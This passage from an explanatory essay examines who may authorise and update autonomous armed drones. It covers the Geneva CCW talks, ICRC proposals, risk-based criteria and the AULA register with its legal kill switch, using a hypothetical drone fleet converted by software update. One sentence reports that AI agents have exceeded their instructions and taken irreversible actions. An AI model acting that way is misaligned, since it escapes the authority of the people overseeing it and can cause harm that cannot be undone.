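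Even if a provider could be excused for reprogramming a president's drones to save a crowd, providers should not necessarily keep the power to do so. The provider would have to hold that power all the time, and it could be stolen, used under pressure or used with bad judgement. Requiring three of five officers to sign any update would prevent the provider from saving the crowd. That drawback seems worth accepting where the officers belong to separate institutions and could refuse the president themselves, but the rule is much harder to defend once he has replaced all five.

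## What rules have been proposed on authority over autonomous armed systems?

Diplomats, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed rules that would apply to many countries, or at least be harder to drop than a ministry's own rules. For example, if a ministry requires three of five officers to sign each update, a new minister can drop that requirement. None of these proposals was in force by early December 2026.

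Most of these proposals concern attacks, not the conversion of drones to other uses, so it helps to ask of each one who may authorise the system, whether the rule covers later updates, what the software provider must do, and whether the rule still applies when a drone moves to police work, peacekeeping or aid.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The wording let states argue over the contents without first deciding whether the result would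 be a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration.

The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed.

The states did not all agree to the same thing, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Türkiye, for instance, accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and would not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day.

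### What counts as an autonomous weapon

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description even if an officer sets the type of target in advance, and even if it does not kill anyone.

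On the last day of the talks, the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said of the final version, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He explained that states had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's main function or the purpose it was designed for.

This helps with converted drones, because an armed autonomous drone would still meet the definition if a government called it a relief aircraft. Lundgren and Wood reached a similar conclusion about armed drones sent only to observe. A drone with its missiles removed would probably fall outside the definition, since it would no longer include a weapon.

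A drone that software blocks from firing is harder to classify. Delegates could argue that it is not capable of engaging a target because it cannot fire today, or that it is capable because a single update would restore the function. The same question applies to the hypothetical fleet of 200 drones even before its conversion. Its crews approve every attack, but if the approval step is only a setting, the software may already be capable of attacking without them.

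The chair also explained when people have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves. An officer who picks out three particular tanks in a field has done so. If the officer instead tells the drones to attack any tank in the valley, the officer has chosen only a category and the drones select the targets, so this arrangement falls within the definition.

### What the December draft would require

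Under the December draft, states should keep autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" and have a human assess the legal obligations. Each state would decide which officer does this. The state should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. For example, a UN mission might let its drones engage at most two incoming attack drones within 5 km of its base during one night.

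One proposed rule is that states should review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Removing a block on weapon release would probably qualify, as would retraining a model to recognise tanks covered in tyres if that doubled the false alarms. Giving another company the signing key would not, because it changes who controls the weapon but not how it targets.

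The draft would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits "without human intervention", for instance by learning during a flight. It does not specify which human must intervene, so an engineer who changed the limits from the provider's office would satisfy it. This provision alone would therefore not prevent an unauthorised conversion, and the state would have to argue that the engineer was outside the chain of command.

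The proposed rules place the duties on states. Governments would have to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, including company staff, and designers would have to take the rules into account. But providers would have no duty to hand over code, keep an old version available or wait for a ministry to approve a change. Türkiye also stated for the record that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

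**Other uses.** The draft covers armed conflict, so it excludes police use and would mostly apply to peacekeepers only while they are fighting. States would have to investigate only incidents that may have broken the law of war, so they would probably not have to investigate a monitoring drone that crashed into a market after a faulty update.

The final report may differ from the December draft on some of these points. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The draft is therefore better evidence of what states discussed than of what they agreed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*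 (2026) also found that the report left out some of the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with the report at a review conference in November. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

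- By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal, which marks it as disputed.
- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

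Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said informally, so his account of Russia's motives needs some caution. The outcome is not in doubt, though. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

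The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". It is progress, because the group will now write an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But the rule that let Russia remove the word "negotiate" will still apply when the instrument is finished.

The main positions in late 2026 were:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions |
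| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Supported developing rules within the CCW, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Wanted a new mandate within the CCW that could win broad support |
| Türkiye | Opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Wanted a binding protocol |

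Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm in war. Austria responded to the idea of more discussion before the conference began by saying that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

### Could the majority go ahead alone?

Campaigners and reporters give different figures for the majority because they count different things. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August campaign paper from Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries that have supported a binding instrument at some point. At the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. More than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, have accepted the expert group's text as a starting point.

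The last figure matters because of Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots explains that any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and that the UN Secretary-General must then ask every member for its view. If a majority agrees, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the CCW may attend. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65, one fewer than the 66. But a state that likes the text may still refuse to support starting talks that the United States and Russia oppose. If two of the 66 held back, the proposal would need the support of another member.

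A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after CCW members failed to agree on a ban. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several countries close to Russia have recently left. For a converted drone, membership would matter most in the state that owns it and the state where its provider works, and the treaty would change very little if neither had joined.

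### The Red Cross's two additions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding limits on autonomous weapons since it published its first full position on them (ICRC, 2021). Its two-tier approach would ban the most dangerous kinds and restrict the others.

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly repeated the call. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they want to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The draft Geneva text that the ICRC reviewed that month already dealt with the first kind. It would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

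For the second kind, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a new paragraph that would forbid states "in all circumstances" to develop or use an autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, or whose target profile (the pattern it looks for) represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful killings, because it may attack civilians as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

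This ban would limit how a fleet converted to flood relief could be rearmed, because the drones' new model detects people. If the ministry refitted the missiles, kept that model and let the software choose what to attack, the target profile would represent people and the weapon would be illegal, even with an officer's approval. The ban would also cover an update that trained a tank-hunting drone to attack soldiers. Someone would still have to find out what the update had trained the drone to do, but lawyers would not have to argue about whether the change was "significant".

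The ICRC's other addition would let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to move troops, but may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become civilian. Earlier versions of the Geneva text contained such a limit, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

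The limit would do little to protect a converted drone that still counted as a military target by nature. An enemy's autonomous interceptor could attack it even while it was mapping a flood.

The ICRC comes closer to addressing police use than the December draft does. It warns that if companies develop weapons that target people, police forces may acquire them and armed groups may modify or misuse them. A ban on development would reduce both risks, though a CCW protocol would be a poor place for detailed police rules. The ICRC (2026) argues in a campaign paper that clear limits would help providers avoid costly redesigns. That seems right for a company starting a new product, but less so for one that has already sold the weapon.

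### The General Assembly, the summits and Congress

States could use the UN General Assembly to avoid the consensus rule, because every UN member has a vote there and none has a veto. The Assembly can recommend rules but cannot impose a weapons treaty. Its resolution 79/62 led to consultations, at which the Netherlands, as chair of the Geneva group, described the group's work. The consultations did not produce a rule on who may authorise a weapon or an update. Stop Killer Robots wanted states to use the Assembly's autumn 2026 session to declare that they intended to start negotiations urgently.

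Governments have also discussed the subject at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include REAIM among the forums that have struggled to produce a usable definition of AI-powered weapons.

A narrower legislative proposal in the United States would require the Pentagon to report to Congress when it waives senior approval. The same officials would stay in charge, but it would be harder for them to skip that approval unnoticed. The legislation would apply to a converted drone only if the new version needed senior approval and someone waived it. It would put no duty on the provider.

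Governments can impose conditions on providers sooner through their own contracts than through a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 briefing on a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) about how states buy military AI. According to SIPRI, buyers specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and check the product during procurement. Before paying, a ministry could therefore demand the second signature on every update, copies of old versions and notice of any withdrawal. Small buyers with only one possible supplier will find this much harder than the Pentagon would.

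### Rules based on what the AI does

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that labels such as "fully autonomous" are the wrong starting point for rules. An exploding drone may switch between needing human approval and choosing its own target during one mission. Software that only advises a commander may still influence a decision to kill. Both could fall outside a rule that covers only weapons that act alone.

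They would apply extra oversight when a military system meets two criteria:

1. The system needs modern AI, such as a neural network, to work, and that AI brings particular risks. It might misidentify targets, escalate a conflict unpredictably, do badly in unfamiliar places or get worse after deployment.
2. The AI helps to decide on, or gives advice about, the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy. Human supervision does not exempt it.

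Suppose the invented fleet's recognition model marks possible targets and a crew approves every shot. Under the Geneva definition, delegates might argue at length over whether such a drone can attack alone. Under the two criteria, it would probably need extra oversight because a neural network helps the crew decide whom to shoot. The old Israeli Harpy attacks by itself but would not need extra oversight, because it follows radar signals in a simple and predictable way.

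The criteria also suit updates better than a single approval before service does. They include "drifting after deployment", so regulators would have reason to re-examine a system when its performance changes, even if nobody had altered its code. Its performance could change if, for example, an enemy adopted new camouflage. A drone converted to flood relief would leave this category once its AI no longer helped anyone use force, but a later update could put it back in.

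The criteria are less helpful on authority, because they identify systems that need attention but don't settle which officer or agency may permit them. They apply to military systems, so a police drone with the same model could fall outside their scope. The paper proposes involving AI researchers throughout regulation, because armed forces often lack the expertise. This would improve the tests, but the only people who know the model well may be the provider's own researchers, who have an interest in the model passing.

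### A register with an accountable officer

In November 2026, a group of lawyers and engineers were proposing the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is closer to a machine-readable chain of command. Their paper, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), starts from a problem that also affects signed updates. Existing technical systems can establish that an AI agent had permission to use a computer or a file, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. The paper mainly concerns businesses, but its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous drones and weapons.

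AULA would work roughly like this:

1. An independent register lists the AI system and ties it to one or more identified legal persons, such as a company or a public body.
2. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document partly written so that a computer can apply it, sets out what the system may do. Cryptography ties the document to the system.
3. The system's proposed acts are checked against the document while it runs. The document can include a clause that brings in the laws in force at that moment.
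4. The responsible person can withdraw the system's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

For armed forces, the paper adds an Accountable Officer within the chain of command and treats the mission plan as one of these legal documents. In the flood example, the register might show that a particular colonel approved version 8 for search flights over one district until Friday, with no weapon release. If the provider then sent a version that unblocked the missiles, the check should stop the drone from firing because the colonel had not approved that change. Investigators would also know whose decision to examine after a crash.

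The clause on current law would be especially useful when a drone is given a new role. A drone lent to the police could switch from the rules of war to the rules of policing without new flight software. But the rules of policing depend on judgements, such as whether a man with a rifle is threatening anybody, and the clause cannot settle these when the camera does not show the necessary facts.

Nobody has shown that AULA would work on an armed drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists defence use among its limits, and empirical validation, a threat model and control of the register among its open questions. These are large gaps for a weapon. If the check runs inside software that the provider can replace, an update can remove both the check and the block on firing. A jammed drone cannot check a distant register to see whether its authorisation has been withdrawn, so it would need an on-board permit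 that expires.

Anyone trying to seize power would also want to control the register. A general could arrest the minister and order the registrar to enter the general's name. Placing the register abroad would protect it from him, but would give a foreign body some of the power that the United States had over the nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries.

Blycha and colleagues also make a legal argument that does not depend on their technology. In published incidents, AI agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so such harm is foreseeable even if nobody can predict exactly what a particular agent will do. They conclude that a responsible official could not authorise an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. This argument is persuasive under ordinary negligence law but less certain for armed forces, which have legal protections that businesses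 lack.

### Objections and replies

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. Autonomy is not visible, and a drone may receive a new capability the day after it passes inspection. The Geneva definition makes this problem more obvious because it depends on capability. Supporters of a treaty can reply that rules are useful even when nobody can check every weapon, and point to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system.

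Partial checks are also possible. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. Inspectors could compare the hash of the version that lawyers reviewed with the hash of the version on the drone. A match would show that the two versions are the same, though not that the software is safe. The check would also require hardware that reports the hash in a way the drone's software cannot falsify.

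Hashes also partly address the objection from secrecy, because they reveal almost nothing about the code. Governments fear that an enemy who knew how a targeting model worked would learn how to fool it, and companies fear losing trade secrets. The December draft accommodates both concerns by keeping the exchange of legal review practices voluntary. But secrecy cannot justify denying a state's own reviewers access to software the state has bought. If a provider denies them access, the ministry can't know whether the update needs a new review under Article 36 or a new approval under the Pentagon's directive.

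Governments also worry that their enemies will ignore limits that they themselves obey. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that this makes states reluctant to regulate alone. How much states would give up depends on the rule. Emil Michael's two examples of urgent need involved shooting down missiles and drones. The ICRC's additions would allow such defences because they target military objects, not people. But an army could not use autonomous weapons to hunt enemy soldiers through a town. The ICRC accepts this loss because it doubts that such weapons can spare the wounded and those who surrender.

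Definitions of autonomous weapons can be too broad or too narrow. Critics of the American definition say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which armed forces have used for decades. Another influential definition covers only machines that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes almost everything in service. The two criteria avoid both extremes but depend on technical judgements about risk, so a ministry might assess its own model generously. Geneva's capability test needs fewer such judgements but deals poorly with drones that could attack on their own if somebody changed a setting.

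States also disagree about what human control means. In a September debate recorded by the United Nations, one delegation argued that control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible after a war crime. Türkiye accepted the term on the understanding that it does not require anyone to control a weapon directly at every moment. These positions are compatible if a commander sets firm limits before launch, but not if an outsider can change those limits afterwards.

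Testing so far has been mostly on paper. During the August and September talks, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law of war to realistic scenarios with autonomous weapons. Such exercises can expose unclear wording but cannot show whether a drone would reject an unauthorised update.

### One unauthorised update under each proposal

Suppose the provider, without an order, blocks every missile on the 200 drones and sends them to follow aid convoys. The December draft would call for a review of the change, but the ministry would learn of the update only after it was installed. The ICRC's additions would not apply, because the update gives the drones no new way to attack. The two criteria might even release the fleet from extra oversight. AULA is the only proposal that could stop the update from taking effect, if its checks ran on hardware the provider could not access.

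The others do better when somebody reverses the conversion, because the drones then become more dangerous:

| Proposal | Who may authorise | Conversion by update | Provider's duties | Police, peacekeeping and aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft from GGE on LAWS | An officer chosen by each state, within a chain of command | Partly: states should review significant changes to targeting or effects | Indirect, through governments | Armed conflict only |
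| Additions from the ICRC | Nobody, for weapons that target people | Partly: covers an update that makes people targets, but not a peaceful one | Indirect: no development of banned weapons | Would help keep banned weapons from police |
| Two criteria from Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Not settled | Partly: covers changes in AI that helps decide on force | Closer technical scrutiny | Military systems only |
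| AULA, from Blycha and colleagues | An Accountable Officer, for armed forces | Yes in principle, but untested | Work within the register and its legal documents | Could cover all three |
| US proposal on reporting waivers | The same Pentagon officials as now | Only if officials waive a required approval | None | No |
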